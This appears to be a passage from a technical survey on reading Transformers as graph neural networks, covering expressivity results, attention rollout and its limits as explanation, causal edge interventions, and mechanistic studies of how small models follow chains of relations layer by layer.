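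Ahvonen and colleagues compared which node properties the two designs can express and found that the answer depends on the arithmetic. With exact real numbers, each design can express properties that the other cannot. Hybrids of GNN and attention can express "more nodes have label p than label q" but not "at least ten nodes have label p", because averages preserve proportions but lose totals. With floating-point numbers, which real computers use, the hybrids can count up to a fixed number but can no longer make that comparison. They become exactly as expressive as GNNs that add a sum over all nodes to every node's state. The proof relies on underflow, the rounding of very small numbers to zero. A theorem that assumes exact real numbers may therefore not hold for Transformers in practice.

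Trained models also suggest that the gap is small. In *Alignment of MPNNs and Graph Transformers*, Nguyen, Yodaiken and Veličković (2024) found that a message-passing network could learn to reproduce the intermediate vectors of a Relational Transformer, a Transformer adapted to graph data. The aggregation function, the virtual node and layer normalisation mattered most. *Are Graph Transformers Necessary?* (2025) replaces the single virtual node with several "fractal nodes", each of which summarises one part of the graph. With 500,000 parameters per model and no positional encodings, the fractal-node model outperformed all the virtual-node methods in the comparison on two peptide datasets.

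These results concern what a network can compute or imitate on graph benchmarks. They don't show that a GNN with a virtual node would learn language as well as a Transformer does.

### How much the graph view explains

One objection to the strongest claim is that message passing is a very broad template. Deep Sets, a 2017 design for unordered collections, transforms each element, sums the results and transforms the sum. This is also message passing on a complete graph, with messages that ignore the receiver, even though the data contain no relations. Joshi himself describes Transformers as "set processing networks". One can also treat message-passing GNNs as Transformers. *Generalizable Insights for Graph Transformers in Theory and Practice* (2025) presents a single Transformer architecture that covers them as well as causal and bidirectional Transformers.

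Lee replies that a wide template lets one field use another's results. For example, repeated mixing makes the nodes of a GNN more and more alike, and residual connections slow this by adding each node's own state back. This gives a reason for a component that Transformer designers had adopted without one. Lee's reply succeeds where a specific result like this applies in both fields.

A second objection is that the complete graph contains no information about the input. Alon and Yahav (2020), in *On the Bottleneck of Graph Neural Networks and its Practical Implications*, tested the effect of discarding a given graph in the last layer of a GNN. The task was to predict 13 chemical properties for each of about 130,000 small molecules, which had 18 atoms on average. They took GNNs that another researcher had already tuned and connected all the atoms in each molecule to each other in the last layer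 only. Error fell by 42% on average across six types of GNN. Doubling the width of the vectors, tested on one type, reduced error by only 5.5%.

Then they connected all atoms in every layer of that one type, and error rose by 1,520%. Access to all nodes helped after earlier layers had used the bonds, but it could not replace the bonds. The result doesn't apply directly to Transformers, because this GNN's weights did not depend on the receiver, so every atom received the same sum. Attention weights do depend on the receiver, but attention still has no access to the bonds, as the error of 0.2340 for the Transformer without identifiers shows. *Adaptive Depth Graph Attention Networks* (2023) reports that even one complete layer substantially lowered a graph attention network's accuracy on Cora, a citation network. Alon and Yahav had classed citation networks as problems that depend mainly on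 close neighbours.

Defenders of the graph view can rightly answer that the informative graph in a Transformer is the attention graph, which the model computes from the input. The rewriting guarantees that this graph exists, but only experiments on trained models can show whether it matches the relations in a problem.

Word order raises a similar difficulty, because it enters through the positional encodings and not through the edges. Kim and colleagues mention a partial answer. TokenGT's better identifiers are Laplacian eigenvectors, a standard set of coordinates for the nodes of a graph. For a simple chain, these coordinates are sine and cosine waves, like the positional encodings of the original Transformer. One can therefore read those encodings as describing a second graph, in which each word is linked to the next. This graph is supplied only through the vectors, and the model need not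 use it.

Qi, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Graph Neural Networks as a Substitute for Transformers in Single-Cell Transcriptomics*, tested how token order affects the gap in accuracy between a "GNN" and a Transformer. Their "GNN" is not given a graph. It learns one table of weights between token types and uses it for every input, while their Transformer computes new weights each time. The models had to predict a hidden value in artificial data made of four tokens in random order, each with a numerical value. The researchers varied how strongly the values depended on the tokens' relative positions. With no dependence, the GNN's error was on average 1.19 times the Transformer's. With the strongest dependence, it was 7.9 times the Transformer's in their results table (their text gives 9.67).

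The next experiment used gene activity in single cells, where the tokens are genes and have no natural order. Both models were trained on 1.8 million human cells. A simple classifier then used their outputs to identify cell types in five other datasets. Average accuracy was 88.56% for the GNN and 88.87% for the Transformer, but the Transformer needed about five to eight times as much memory as the GNN.

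The experiments by Qi and colleagues support the view that a fixed table of weights is enough when two tokens relate in much the same way in every input, as two genes may from cell to cell. This is narrower than their conclusion that the two architectures are equivalent once positions are removed. A model that chains facts in a prompt needs weights that depend on the input, because "A leads to B" may hold in one prompt and not in the next. Graph attention networks also have such weights, so the experiments distinguish fixed edges from computed ones, not GNNs from Transformers.

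The MLP is a harder problem for the graph view. It contains most of a layer's parameters, but the rewriting only places it inside the update function, which can be any computation on a single node. If a model has stored a fact in its parameters that the prompt does not contain, a step of reasoning could take place inside one node, and no edge in the attention graph would correspond to it.

### Other readings of the same formula

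Attention can also be described without graphs, for example as an associative memory, which finds items by their content instead of their address. The keys label the stored values, and a query retrieves the values whose keys resemble it. If one score is 10 and another is 0, the first value gets a weight of 0.99995, which is almost an exact lookup. A language model adds a new key and value to this memory with each token it generates.

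Kernel smoothing, a method from statistics, gives another reading. To estimate a quantity at some point, one averages the observations made elsewhere and gives nearer ones more weight. In attention, the query is the point, the keys are the locations of the observations and the values are the observations. Ma and colleagues derive a variant in which "nearer" has its literal meaning. Leaving out the division by $\sqrt d$, it subtracts half of each key's squared length from its score:

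$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(q\cdot k-\tfrac12\|k\|^2\big)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(-\tfrac12\|q-k\|^2\big)$$

The two sides are equal because their scores differ only by half the squared length of the query, which is the same for all keys and cancels in the softmax. The weights now follow a bell curve in the distance between query and key. In the earlier three-token example, token 3's weights would change from 0.212, 0.212 and 0.576 to 0.274, 0.274 and 0.452. Ordinary attention favours long keys, and token 3 has the longest. When all keys have the same length, the two versions give the same weights.

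*Attention as Binding* (Dhayalkar, 2026) describes attention in terms of variables. Queries and keys represent roles, such as the subject of a sentence, and values represent whatever fills those roles. On this reading, reasoning errors occur when the model mixes up which filler belongs to which role. Unlike the memory and kernel readings, this one is only approximate, as Dhayalkar acknowledges. It requires the vectors for different roles to be nearly at right angles, and in trained models they often aren't.

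These readings give the same numbers because they interpret the same formula. The memory reading is the most natural one for a single lookup, such as finding where B leads. The graph reading works better when one lookup depends on another, because it treats the output of one round as the input of the next and includes routes across several layers. That makes it a good framework for multi-step reasoning, but it doesn't show which routes a trained model uses.

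### Joshi's hardware argument

Transformers may owe their success partly to what Joshi calls the "hardware lottery", Sara Hooker's term for the way available hardware helps decide which research ideas succeed. So even if Transformers are GNNs on a complete graph, their success may not show that the complete graph is the right one.

A Transformer computes the scores for all pairs of tokens with one large matrix multiplication and the weighted sums with another, and current chips are built for exactly this. A typical GNN keeps a list of each node's neighbours. In every round it fetches the senders' states from scattered places in memory, computes the messages and adds them up at the receivers. A molecule with 18 atoms and 19 bonds needs 38 messages per round, while the complete graph needs 324. Yet the sparse version is usually slower to train. Joshi adds that large Transformers can learn to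 concentrate on nearby tokens when that helps, so they lose little by starting from the complete graph.

This is an argument, not a measurement, and Joshi notes a limit to it. Very sparse or extremely large graphs are better suited to message passing along the given edges. The number of attention weights grows with the square of the number of nodes. For 500,000 nodes, one head would have 250 billion weights, or a terabyte at four bytes each.

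De Schouwer and colleagues avoid storing every attention score by keeping only the *k* largest for each node. Their method processed graphs of that size on a single chip and ran up to ten times faster than full attention, although it still computes every score once. They also proved that Transformers restricted this way can approximate any full-attention Transformer as closely as desired. A Transformer can therefore do without most of the edges in its complete graph if it can choose which ones to keep for each input.

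## From attention weights to a map of information flow

Each attention graph covers only one head in one layer. To find out how much the last token depends on the first after all the layers, researchers combine these graphs into one. The result looks like a map of where information went, but its numbers can change a lot depending on the conventions used to combine the graphs.

### Averaging the heads and multiplying the layers

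Researchers usually begin by averaging the heads of each layer, which loses the differences between them. In the three-token example, one head gave token 2 weights of 0.269 for token 1 and 0.731 for itself, and a second head gave it the reverse. Their average is 0.5 and 0.5, the same as for two heads that each weight both tokens equally.

The next step is to multiply the layers' matrices. Suppose the example has two layers with the same weights and only the original head, so that token 3's weights are 0.212 on token 1, 0.212 on token 2 and 0.576 on itself in both layers. Information can reach token 3 from token 1 by three routes. Each route's share is the product of the weights along it, and the matrix product adds up these shares.

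| Route from token 1 to token 3 | Attention only | With the residual connection |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at token 1, then moves to token 3 | 1 × 0.212 = 0.212 | 1 × 0.106 = 0.106 |
| Moves to token 2, then to token 3 | 0.269 × 0.212 = 0.057 | 0.134 × 0.106 = 0.014 |
| Moves to token 3, then stays there | 0.212 × 0.576 = 0.122 | 0.106 × 0.788 = 0.084 |
| Total | 0.39 | 0.20 |

The last column uses attention rollout, the method from *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020). Because the residual connection adds each token's old state to what it receives, attention rollout averages each attention matrix with the identity matrix before multiplying the matrices together. This changes token 3's weights to 0.106, 0.106 and 0.788, and reduces its dependence on token 1 from 0.39 to 0.20.

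Giving the identity a share of one half is correct if the value and output matrices leave vectors unchanged, as in this example. In a trained model, the attention output may be much larger or smaller than the old state. If the attention output made up a tenth of the new state, the answer would be 0.04.

Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and calculates the most that could pass from one token to another. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe allows. Here all three routes have a narrowest pipe of 0.106 and share no pipes, so together they can carry 0.32. The three calculations so far give 0.39, 0.20 and 0.32 from the same weights.

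The causal mask also makes rollout favour earlier tokens. If every token in the example divided its attention evenly among the tokens it may attend to, rollout would attribute 0.32 of token 3 to token 1 and 0.24 to token 2. Token 1 gets more only because token 2 can pass on what it received from token 1, but not the reverse. Abnar and Zuidema, who tested only models without a causal mask, warn that both of their methods will favour the earliest tokens in a model that has one.

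They tested the maps on a small Transformer that had to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. In "the key to the cabinets", the answer depends on "key". They replaced each word in turn with a placeholder, measured how much the predicted probability of the correct answer changed, and compared the ranking of words by this change with the ranking by attention. At the last of six layers, the average rank correlation was 0.29 for the raw weights, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. Combining the layers helped a great deal in this model, but it helped little in a larger pretrained model that classified the sentiment of sentences, where none of the three methods correlated above 0.14 with a gradient-based measure of importance.

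### Maps of models trained on graphs

When the data come with a graph, researchers can check whether the attention graph resembles it. *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs*, which Joshi co-wrote with Batu El and others, did this for four designs:

- Each node attends only to its neighbours, with fixed weights.
- Each node attends only to its neighbours, with learned weights.
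- Each node attends to all nodes, with a bonus for nodes that are close in the graph.
- Each node attends to all nodes, with no information about the graph.

The researchers trained models with one or two layers and one or two heads on seven datasets. Each dataset is a single graph whose nodes the model must classify. Cora and Citeseer are networks of scientific papers, Chameleon and Squirrel are networks of Wikipedia articles, and Cornell, Texas and Wisconsin are networks of university web pages. They averaged the heads and multiplied the layers, without adding the residual connection. Then they kept the strongest edges, about as many as the original graph had, and scored the match from 0 to 100%. For one layer and one head, the two designs with attention to all nodes compare as follows:

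| Dataset | Accuracy with bonus | Accuracy without | Match with bonus | Match without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 85% | 69% | 46.8% | 0.1% |
| Citeseer | 75% | 69% | 28.2% | 0.2% |
| Chameleon | 57% | 49% | 51.0% | 0.8% |
| Squirrel | 40% | 35% | 84.1% | 0.1% |
| Cornell | 65% | 69% | 57.4% | 0.2% |
| Texas | 77% | 75% | 58.4% | 0.6% |
| Wisconsin | 80% | 81% | 58.1% | 1.5% |

Across all model sizes, the match was 28% to 86% with the bonus and below 4% without it. The free design spread its attention about evenly between neighbours and other nodes. This is not very surprising, because the design never received the edges and could only have inferred them from the words on each page.

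Two models can be about equally accurate while their maps look very different. On the web pages, where linked pages usually belong to different categories, the two designs differed in accuracy by at most four points with one layer and by up to nine with two. In the models with the bonus, each node attended mostly to itself, especially with two layers. In the free models, all nodes attended strongly to the same few "reference nodes". The researchers suggest that the free models classify a page by comparing it with these nodes. They didn't test this by removing a reference node, so the nodes could instead be attention sinks, which receive large weights although their content matters little.

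The restricted designs were clearly better on the citation networks. With two layers and one head, learned attention to neighbours reached 87% on Cora, compared with 69% for free attention. The paper acknowledges that its models are small and that multiplying matrices may miss the non-linear steps between layers.

### Replacing a hand-drawn graph in robot control

Robot control gives a more practical test, because engineers can draw the graph themselves. In 2020, *My Body is a Cage* examined two GNN controllers for simulated walking robots, in which nodes were limbs and edges joined connected limbs. Replacing the body's graph with a star, in which one central node connects to all others, didn't harm either controller. A Transformer that ignored the body's graph clearly outperformed the GNNs. Its attention weights changed as the robot moved, and in the first layer the limbs attended to an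 upper leg when that leg was near the ground.

*Iterative Compositional Data Generation for Robot Control* (Pham, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) cites the view of Transformers as GNNs as its reason for letting a model learn how the parts of a task interact. Each task combines a robot arm, an object, an obstacle and a goal. An earlier controller used a fixed, hand-designed order of modules for these parts. The new one gave each part its own token and let attention connect them. After training on 14 tasks, it succeeded about twice as often as the hand-designed controller on 32 tasks it hadn't seen.

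For a related model that generates training data, Pham and colleagues made two maps. One shows average attention weights. For the other, they set each part's token to zero and measured how much every output changed. Both maps show that the robot arm matters to the other parts. But every part attended most strongly to the arm, while the intervention showed that most outputs depended mainly on their own part's token. The residual connection is a likely reason, since it carries a token's own information forward without any attention weight. (The attention map came from a one-layer version of the model, although the arm also received the most attention in the full version.)

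### Why a weight is not an influence

An attention head adds up messages, each of which is a token's value vector multiplied by its attention weight. If one token has a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 1, and another has a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 20, their messages have lengths 0.9 and 2, so the token with the smaller weight sends the larger message. Messages can also cancel each other out, which weights can't show because they are never negative. And if two tokens have the same value vector, moving weight from one to the other doesn't change the head's output.

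Attention sinks also distort the map. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, measured how attention falls with distance in several language models. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, the weight at a distance of exactly 100 tokens jumped to more than three times the weight at a distance of five, because their sampling method made that position coincide with the first token of the text, which is a sink. They excluded the measurement, but a map that averages over tokens and layers includes all such weights.

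After a token receives information, its MLP changes that information, and could discard it, before the token passes anything on. Rollout ignores this and assumes that when information goes from token 1 through token 2 to token 3, token 2 forwards a fixed fraction of it.

For multi-step reasoning, the map's most serious omission is that it doesn't show how one layer's output helps determine the next layer's weights. Suppose the last token first looks up where A leads, finds B, and then uses B as a query to find the fact "B leads to C". The map would include a weight on each fact, but it wouldn't show that the first lookup determined the second, because rollout follows only what the value vectors carry and the first result acts through the query. The map also misses this dependence in induction heads, in which an earlier head supplies the information that the later head uses to choose its target.

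In deep models these omissions can make the map wrong. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (*Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, 2026) studied Transformers that predict a person's age from blood and metabolic measurements. Each row of the rollout matrix shows how much one receiver draws on each input. Multiplying such matrices tends to make the rows alike, so every receiver seems to draw on the inputs in the same proportions. They measured this with the Dobrushin coefficient, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two most different rows. It is 1 when two rows put weight on entirely different inputs and 0 when all rows are identical. In the three-token example it falls from 0.89 after one layer of rollout to 0.80 after two.

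Rola (2026), in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, found that for DINOv2-L, a 24-layer image model, the rollout averaged over 512 images had a coefficient of 0.0022. This would mean that all image patches end up with nearly the same content. Yet the model's patch vectors are good enough to label individual pixels and estimate depth, which would be impossible if the patches were interchangeable. Rola concludes that the patches must be kept different by the parts that rollout leaves out or simplifies: the value and output matrices, the MLP, the normalisation and the true strength of the residual connection.

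### The dispute over weights as explanations

Researchers disagreed about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions long before these results. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace studied recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, with a single attention layer on top. The weights correlated only weakly with other measures of a word's importance, such as the effect of leaving the word out. Jain and Wallace could also often replace a model's weights with very different ones and get almost the same prediction. They argued that if two different sets of weights fit the same prediction, neither can be a faithful explanation of it.

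Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first finding but disputed the second. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. A yes-or-no answer about a 179-word film review depends on a single number, and it's easy to find many weightings that yield the same number. The weights can still be one explanation, even if others are possible.

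Wiegreffe and Pinter also checked whether the models needed attention by training versions that weighted all words equally. On two news datasets, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, hardly changed (from 0.964 to 0.960 on one), so those datasets can't show whether attention explains a model's predictions. When the task was to predict diabetes from hospital notes, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

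Next, they gave the attention weights of a trained model to a simpler network that processed each word separately. On the diabetes task, this network scored 0.753 with the trained weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself, and 0.404 with equal weights. They then trained a second model to imitate the original's predictions with weights as different as possible from the original's. With these weights, the simpler network scored only 0.503. On a task of predicting the type of a patient's anaemia, however, the second model's weights worked as well as the original's. Trained weights therefore contain information about which words matter, though sometimes a different set works equally well.

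The two sides partly meant different things by "explanation". The review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) distinguishes plausible explanations, which make sense to people, from faithful ones, which describe how the model reached its output. A heatmap that highlights sensible words is plausible, but only an intervention can show that it's faithful. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) concluded that neither side had definitive theoretical support.

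### Recent tests of faithfulness

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, ran a much larger test on modern language models. They used 3,270 yes-or-no questions, each with a passage of text, and removed one sentence at a time to see how the model's confidence in its answer changed. Then they combined the attention weights in three ways, including rollout, and checked how well each predicted these changes. The median r², the share of variation in one quantity that another accounts for, was between 0.002 and 0.003 for all three, so attention predicted almost none of the variation in how confidence changed.

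These figures compare attention in one model with the effects of removing sentences in another, which could make attention look less faithful than it is within a single model. But the effects agreed fairly well between models, with a median r² of 0.451, so this can't explain most of the gap. Attention patterns agreed even better, with a median of about 0.9 for mean attention among the open models. Finding the same pattern in several models is therefore weak evidence that it shows what they rely on. How the attention weights were combined also mattered, because rollout was almost uncorrelated with the mean or the maximum of the same weights.

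Dangal and Shakya changed the attention weights directly. They added a bonus to the scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in all layers and heads, which raised the attention these tokens received by 16 to 24%. Predictions didn't improve in GPT-2 or LLaMA-3.2-1B, seemed to get worse in LLaMA-3.2-3B, and changed in both directions in OPT-1.3B, with almost no net effect. They conclude that such tokens contribute through what their vectors contain, rather than through how much attention they receive. The result supports the narrower conclusion that more attention to a token doesn't necessarily help. It doesn't show that the weights have no effect, because they pushed all heads in the same direction and confirmed the increase only over short distances.

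*When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026) found mixed evidence that attention is faithful in a system that detects faked speech. In one setting, attention to a feature correlated with its measured contribution (0.62). In another, the correlation was −0.28 and not statistically significant, and the system kept attending to a group of features even though removing them lowered its error. The attention map was equally stable in both settings, so its stability did not indicate whether it was faithful.

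Rollout can't show why a classifier chose one class over another, because it estimates how much each part of an image contributes to the vector that the classifier reads, regardless of which class scores highest (*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, 2026). Rollout also assigns weight to edges that a model has removed. *RhythmFormer*, which estimates a person's pulse from video of their face, keeps only the strongest attention weights in each layer. *Explaining RhythmFormer* (2026) reports that about 48% of the weight that rollout assigns between different tokens falls on pairs whose direct connection the model had cut. Information can still travel between these tokens through a third, so this isn't necessarily an error, but it makes the map a poor guide to which direct connections the model uses.

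### Cutting single edges

A causal intervention can test a single edge. A researcher masks the edge in one head of one layer, just as the causal mask removes edges, then runs the rest of the model and measures the change in the output.

In the three-token example, cutting the edge from token 1 to token 3 in the second layer leaves the other two routes intact. But the softmax then divides the missing weight among the remaining senders, so token 3's weight on token 2 rises from 0.212 to 0.269 and its weight on itself from 0.576 to 0.731. This changes two messages that the researcher meant to leave alone. The researcher can avoid this by keeping all the weights and replacing only token 1's message with the one it sends in a different prompt.

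Interventions like these can show that a route matters even when a map makes it seem unimportant. The route through token 2 accounts for only 7% of token 1's total share in token 3 under rollout. But if token 2 stands for the B that links "A leads to B" with "B leads to C", the reasoning may depend on this route. Cutting it would show whether the answer changes. Conversely, the 2026 review of head interventions describes earlier work in which heads that attended strongly to adjacent tokens were among the least important when researchers removed them.

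Cutting an edge can still give a misleading result. If two routes carry the same information, cutting only one may have no effect, even though the model needs at least one of them. An intervention can also put the model into a state that never occurs in normal use. Chlenski and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their own method, which removes sentences.

The number of edges makes thorough testing difficult. A nine-token prompt has 45 edges per head, so a model with 48 heads has 2,160 edges to test. In the same model, a thousand-token prompt has about 24 million. Researchers therefore use maps to choose which edges to cut, or build other kinds of graph, such as attribution graphs, whose edges show how much a model's internal features contribute to one another. Small models trained on short prompts with a known problem graph are much easier to test thoroughly.

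## Following a chain of relations, one per layer

The last token can attend directly to every other token, so a model needs multiple layers mostly because each hop in the problem graph depends on the result of the one before. Suppose a prompt lists four facts in random order, A→B, D→E, B→C and E→F, and then ends with A to ask which letter is two steps away. Assume for now that each fact occupies one token. In the first layer, the last token's query can contain A, so an attention head can select A→B. It can't yet select B→C over E→F, because the last token's vector contains neither B nor E. Once the first layer has added B to that vector, the second layer can select B→C.

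The last token could instead collect all four facts in the first layer and let the MLP sort them. That might work for four facts, but with more, a fixed-size vector would have to hold the whole problem graph. Other tokens can also do part of the work in parallel, which lets some models cover several relations in one layer, though the models in this section mostly cover one.

### Two dependent rounds in an induction head

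Assuming that one token holds a whole fact leaves out the layer needed to gather the fact there. For example, an induction head can find the token that followed an earlier A only because a head in a previous layer has marked each token with its predecessor.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) defines induction heads by what they do, so the definition also applies to large models whose wiring is hard to trace. The model is given a random sequence of tokens that repeats, so it can't rely on word pairs it has memorised. A head counts as an induction head if it attends to the token that came after the current token's earlier occurrence and makes that token more likely as the next output.

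Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* that a single layer can do this only if it is very large. Their test sequence is *k* pairs of symbols followed by a question mark. The first symbol of each pair is 0, except in one pair where it is a question mark, and the second symbol is 0 or 1. The correct output is the symbol that follows the earlier question mark.

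In the exact message-passing form of attention, the last token receives a sum of exponentials and a sum of weighted values. With only one layer, the second symbols contribute the same amount to these sums wherever the earlier question mark stands, because their vectors don't yet include their predecessors. Any of the *k* symbols could be the answer, so this contribution must contain all of them. The number of heads times the vector size times the bits per number must therefore grow at least in proportion to the length of the text. With two layers, one head per layer and vectors of fixed size are enough, and only the bits per number have to grow, in proportion to the logarithm of the length.

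*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves a similar gap between one and two layers for models that search a graph and write down each move. On dense graphs with *N* nodes, the size of a one-layer model must grow at least as fast as *N*². A two-layer model needs a size of only about *N* log *N*, and its first layer again supplies information about predecessors.

### A model that climbs a tree

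An induction head needs two rounds but follows only one relation. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) studied a small model that has to follow many. Each prompt describes a tree of 16 numbered nodes, each with at most two children. It lists the 15 edges as parent-child pairs, then names a goal and the root. The goal is always a leaf (a node without children), and the model must write the path to it from the root.

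The first step is the hardest. If the root has two children, then to choose correctly the model must compute in one forward pass which one leads to the goal. Going up the tree is easier than going down, because every node except the root has exactly one parent.

The model has 1.2 million parameters, six layers with one attention head each, and vectors of 128 numbers. Brinkmann and colleagues trained it on 150,000 random trees, a tiny fraction of all possible ones, and shuffled the edges in each prompt. It was 99.7% correct on 15,000 new trees.

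In the first layer, the token for the child in each edge attends to the parent token just before it and copies it. The last token of the prompt copies the goal. To check this, the researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read a given piece of information from a model's internal vectors. An F1 score of 1 means that the probe reads it perfectly:

| Information | Token | Score before layer 1 | Score after layer 1 |
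|---|---|---|---|
| Both ends of the edge | Parent | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Both ends of the edge | Child | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| The goal | Last token | 0.03 | 1.00 |

The parent token can't hold the whole edge, because the causal mask stops it from receiving anything from the child token that follows.

Brinkmann and colleagues call the heads in the later layers deduction heads. If the last token's vector contains a node, a deduction head finds the edge in which that node is the child and copies the parent. Given the text "A B … B", an induction head would predict whatever followed the first B, whereas a deduction head returns A. Each layer after the first can climb one edge this way, so six layers can climb five edges.

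### One run on the attention graph

Maltoni and Ferrara (2025), in *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, illustrate the climb with a tree in which the path from the root to the goal is 4, 8, 2, 5, 9. The 15 edges, in the order of the prompt, are 11→7, 8→2, 12→3, 11→15, 6→14, 4→8, 10→12, 15→6, 2→5, 4→13, 12→0, 6→1, 8→11, 5→9 and 13→10. The prompt ends with the goal, 9, and the root, 4. In a five-layer model, the last token does the following:

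| Layer | The last token attends to | It receives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the goal | 9 |
| 2 | the 9 in 5→9 | 5 |
| 3 | the 5 in 2→5 | 2 |
| 4 | the 2 in 8→2 | 8 |
| 5 | the 8 in 4→8 | 4 |

On the problem graph, this is a walk of four edges:

$$9\xrightarrow{\text{layer 2}}5\xrightarrow{\text{layer 3}}2\xrightarrow{\text{layer 4}}8\xrightarrow{\text{layer 5}}4$$

The climb has now reached the root from node 8, so the model outputs 8. The next forward pass starts again from the goal, with 8 as the new last token, and has one edge fewer to climb.

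In the attention graph of the same run, however, all the arrows in the table point to one token, and no information travels more than two hops. For example, information about the 4 in 4→8 moves to the 8 beside it in layer 1, and from there to the last token in layer 5.

Attention rollout doesn't show that the lookups depend on each other, but an intervention could. If someone replaced the 5 that arrives in layer 2 with a 10, the head in layer 3 should attend to the 10 in 13→10 and return 13. The head in layer 4 should then return 4, and the model should take the wrong branch by choosing 13 as its first step.

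Brinkmann and colleagues ran a related test called causal scrubbing. If their account is right, the only relevant information the head in layer 3 writes is the node two edges above the goal. Swapping its output between two trees with the same node in that position should then leave the predictions unchanged, even if the rest of the trees differ. They made such swaps for each head and measured how much worse the predictions became. For paths of up to five edges, the model kept close to 100% of its performance. This is stronger evidence than the probes provide, because a probe can find information that the model never uses.

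### Paths longer than five edges

A 16-node tree can have a path of up to 15 edges, so many paths are too long for this climb. On these longer paths, swaps in the first four layers did little harm, but swaps in the last two layers made the model give confident wrong answers. The heads in the last two layers must therefore be doing something else.

Part of the answer is that other tokens also climb. Commas contain no useful information, and neither do tokens whose content the model has already copied elsewhere. The model uses some of these, which the researchers call register tokens, as working memory. Each one climbs from some node in the tree while the last token climbs from the goal. Suppose the last token holds the path B → C → goal, and a register token holds A → E → B. Both paths contain B, so if the last token copies the register token's path, it moves up two edges at once.

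A probe could read the expected partial paths from the register tokens after layer 4, with an F1 score of 0.93. Replacing the register tokens' vectors at that point with vectors from other trees had no effect on paths of up to four edges and very little at five, but it clearly harmed predictions on longer paths. Partial paths matter when the simple climb is too short, although they didn't account for the whole prediction.

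The model also has a rule of thumb that favours non-leaf children of the current node, since a leaf can't be on the path to a goal far below. In the example tree, node 11 has two children, the leaf 7 and the node 15, so the rule would favour 15.

The heads in the last two layers implement this rule by attending to almost all edges except those that start at the current node. Each edge they attend to raises the score of its parent and lowers the score of its child. Most nodes are a parent in some edges and a child in another, so the effects roughly cancel. Leaves are never parents, so their scores fall. The scores of the current node's children are not lowered, because the heads skip the edges that lead to them, so those with children of their own end up with the highest scores.

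The rule works best on very long paths. A path of 13 edges contains 14 of the 16 nodes, so there are at most two wrong turns. Because the model may have few real choices to make on the longest paths, its high accuracy doesn't show that it always finds the whole path.

Brinkmann and colleagues also limited their analysis to prompts that list the edges from the leaves up to the root, although they trained the model on shuffled edges. The order matters most for register tokens, since each can climb only along edges that come before it in the prompt. In a preliminary look at other orders, the researchers saw similar mechanisms that used different register tokens.

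### What the graph view predicted

Some of these findings follow from the token graph and its mask. The goal comes after all the edges in the prompt, so no edge token can receive information from it. Any search that starts from the goal must therefore take place in the few tokens after it, and earlier tokens must compute without information about the goal. The register tokens fit this description. Many default to a particular node, which depends on their position in the prompt, and use another only if that node is a leaf or hasn't appeared yet.

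The message-passing form doesn't determine which token stores the intermediate nodes between layers, or whether the search runs up or down the tree. The search runs up because each node in the problem graph has only one parent.

Only experiments could show that the model climbs one edge per layer, because the same architecture permits faster schemes. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) found one in models trained on a similar task. The graph view would not have suggested the rule about leaves either, because that rule adds up small contributions from nearly all edges and follows no path. Brinkmann and colleagues could read the second layer's behaviour from its matrices. The MLPs, which the graph view places inside the update function, made this intractable for later layers, so the researchers had to rely on interventions there.

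### Repetitions and other small models

Maltoni and Ferrara repeated the experiment with three changes. They counted correct whole paths, where the original code had counted correct tokens. They changed how the trees were numbered, because a child away from the main path had always had a higher number than its parent, which gave the model a clue. They also used the same token for a node whether it appeared as parent or child, where the original had used separate tokens. The model still got 99.9% of whole paths right, and the researchers again found the climb. They could not explain exactly how the model merges partial paths.

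They also tested whether a model learns to climb if it only has to say whether the goal is reachable from the root. With the clue in the numbering, accuracy reached 80 to 90%. Without it, accuracy stayed at 50 to 60%, barely better than guessing. Having to write the path seems to help because the path includes easy cases. Early in training, the model got the last nodes of each path right, since these are close to the goal, and only later the first ones. A model with two layers and no MLPs can do the task if it writes the steps in the order of the climb, from goal to root.

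Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, found that a model trained on a different task also follows one relation per layer. Each prompt mixes together five separate chains of the form A→B, B→C, and the model must predict where one of them ends. The model has three layers with one head each. In layer 1, each fact's second token copies its first. In layer 2, the last token finds B, and in layer 3 it uses B to find C. At that rate, a chain of *k* relations takes *k* + 1 layers. Fewer layers would be enough in theory, but the model didn't learn such a scheme in training. For the first several hundred training steps, it only guessed among the five endpoints. Then its accuracy rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

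In both tasks, the facts are in the prompt. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, instead trained GPT-2-type models on facts about invented people, then asked questions such as "Who is the instructor of the teacher of Jennifer?" The prompt contains only the question, so the facts have to come from the model's parameters, and the attention graph has no edges for them. The models still followed the relations in order through the layers. In questions with four relations, replacing the last token's vector with one that implied a different first person had the most effect in layer 1. Changing the second person had an effect mainly in layers 2 and 3, and changing later people had an effect in later layers. The layered order therefore doesn't depend on attention finding each fact in the text.

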